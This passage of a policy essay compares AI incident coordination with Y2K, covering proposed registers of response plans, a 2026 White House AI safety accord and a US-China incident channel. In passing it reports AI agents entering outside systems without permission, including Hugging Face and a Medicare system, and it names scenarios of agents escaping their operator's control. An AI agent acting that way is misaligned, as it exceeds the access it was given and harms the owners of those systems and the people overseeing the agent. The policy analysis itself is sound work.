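*Y2K: Successful Practice for AI Alignment*, which a software maintenance specialist wrote for an online forum after watching Thomas's lecture, treats Y2K as a success that people should hope to repeat with AI. The writer contrasts Y2K with the response to COVID-19, which he thinks failed. The hopeful view has a good deal of support, since rival companies and even rival governments worked together on Y2K.

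Governments also cooperated on Y2K before any disaster, which makes it an important exception to the general idea that they act only after a catastrophe. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that lasting international rules rarely come from foresight alone, drawing on the financial crisis of 2007–08, a worldwide ransomware attack in 2017 and the pandemic. Y2K is not quite an exception to that claim, because it left no lasting international body.

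The forum discussion also contains strong reasons to doubt that the lessons of Y2K would carry over. *Y2K: Successful Practice for AI Alignment* points out that Y2K had a definite end and no opponent that adapted to repairs, and that anyone could change a computer's clock to see what would happen if they did nothing. One participant thought that being able to run this test must have been decisive. Another noted that firms could fit Y2K work into budgets over about three years, whereas governments had about three weeks to decide what to do about COVID-19 in March 2020.

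Experiments on cooperation also suggest that the lack of a deadline would make coordination harder. Mengesha's 2026 conference paper, *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, describes games in which players must together contribute enough money to avoid a catastrophic loss. When they do not know how much is enough, contributions collapse, even among players who want to cooperate, because each expects the others to hold back. With Y2K, everyone at least knew when the money and work were needed.

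These games involve an uncertain threshold, which differs slightly from an uncertain date, and the players were not regulated companies. Still, the games help explain why a general warning that AI might fail someday is unlikely to produce anything like the spending of 1999.

Parts of the Year 2000 effort could still be repeated without a known deadline. The deadline explains much of the urgency, but bank examinations and anonymous industry surveys like NERC's don't need one. A government would have to find another way to create the pressure that made people set them up and keep them going.

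Actual failures may create some of that pressure. About ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, six large technology companies signed a safety accord with President Trump. The timing suggests that the incident helped, but other incidents and warnings had also occurred by then. The companies also promised much less than bank regulators had demanded in 1998.

### Plans agreed before a crisis

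Mengesha proposes to replace the deadline with commitments that take effect when something specific happens. His complaint is that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing harm and say little about how several organisations would respond together if prevention failed. He would have a public authority keep a register of response plans, which would work as follows:

1. An independent panel writes a set of scenarios, such as a faulty model update or agents that escape their operator's control.
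2. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would use.
3. The authority compares the plans, looking for gaps and conflicts, and tests them.
4. It revises the scenarios after drills and real incidents.

Comparing the plans could reveal problems that no single plan would show. In the hypothetical failure above, each of the 1,000 customers might sensibly plan to switch to the second-largest provider, but that provider would then receive all of them in one afternoon. Regulators had the same worry about where Envoy's banks would go if First Data missed its deadline.

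Mengesha would reward good plans with, for example, access to publicly funded computers or eligibility for government contracts. Companies might also have to post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act as promised. He still expects resistance, because writing down when it will stop a service limits a company's freedom to decide later. The trigger is also hard to choose. One that is too sensitive will cause false alarms that teach people to ignore it, while one that is not sensitive enough will let harm build up before anyone acts.

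The register is still only a proposal. Mengesha cites as a model the International Health Regulations, which require countries to report certain health threats within a set time, but these rules have a mixed record. They were in force when COVID-19 appeared, yet Wilkinson and colleagues cite the disjointed response to the pandemic as a warning. Filing a plan also does not ensure that people will follow it. During the electricity drill in December 1998, some operators could not find the right screen, a problem that reading their plan would not have revealed.

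Wilkinson and colleagues want countries to draft agreements now that they could adopt quickly after a crisis. They also want governments to give AI safety institutes formal duties in an emergency and to decide in advance what would trigger emergency powers, such as the power to order a model shut down. Australia's experience supports the case for formal duties, since its institute had existed since early 2026 but nobody was required to call it.

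An AI company could commit to telephoning the owner of any outside system within 24 hours of learning that one of its agents had entered the system without permission. In the Medicare case, this would have cut the time between OpenAI's record and its email from 29 days to one, and the total delay from 83 days to 55. To shorten the delay further, OpenAI would have had to detect the access sooner.

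### What the White House accord provides

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a safety accord at the end of September 2026. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it morally binding, according to a Czech news report (iDNES.cz, 2026, *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*).

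On 3 December the companies met administration officials and agreed on dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists:

- by 31 December 2026, form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of models, and announce a process for putting internal controls in place;
- by 31 January 2027, have minimum standards for those controls, and aim to have an independent committee of the board meet to review compliance.

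The controls are supposed to keep models from entering "digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". If they work, they could shorten the time before a company notices what its agents have done, which was the longest part of the Medicare delay. An external auditor might also find problems that a company was not looking for.

None of the commitments reported in December sets a deadline for telling a system's owner that an agent has entered it. They also don't include a shared contact list, a joint drill or a plan for customers who lose access to a model. The accord therefore covers only some of what bank regulators asked of service providers in 1998, and has no examiners or fines. It also leaves out the hospitals, banks and other organisations that would have to find and correct a model's wrong decisions.

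The government has also created a body a little like the President's Council. In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). They are more powerful than the agency representatives who sat on Koskinen's Council, and some could give orders to their own departments during a crisis.

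The President's Council existed to keep systems working, but iDNES.cz reports that Trump said the force would coordinate the federal government's work so that America continued to lead the world in superintelligence. The December meeting shows that members of the force can bring the main AI companies together and get dates from them, which is how Koskinen worked too. They could use such meetings to arrange contacts and drills.

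### The channel between the United States and China

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The channel could be valuable if AI agents from one country got into the other's infrastructure. A researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* pointed out that it is unclear how either government would convince the other that such an intrusion was not a deliberate attack. OpenAI took nine days to discover that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. Either government might have to answer the other's accusation much sooner than that, before the company responsible knew the facts.

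The agreement left the practical details open. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in the same article, asked whether the text defined an incident and who would answer on each side. On 11 November, Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported that Bessent still described a direct channel for serious incidents as a goal of the coming talks.

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer communication on AI safety risks. The article does not mention a working channel. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement included that agreement.

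The American and Russian officers in Colorado had much more information in 1999, because their governments had agreed on what to tell each other about each missile launch. For an AI incident, governments might report when the activity began, which systems the agents entered, which company was running them and whether it had stopped them. The two governments could agree on such a list without revealing how their most advanced models work.
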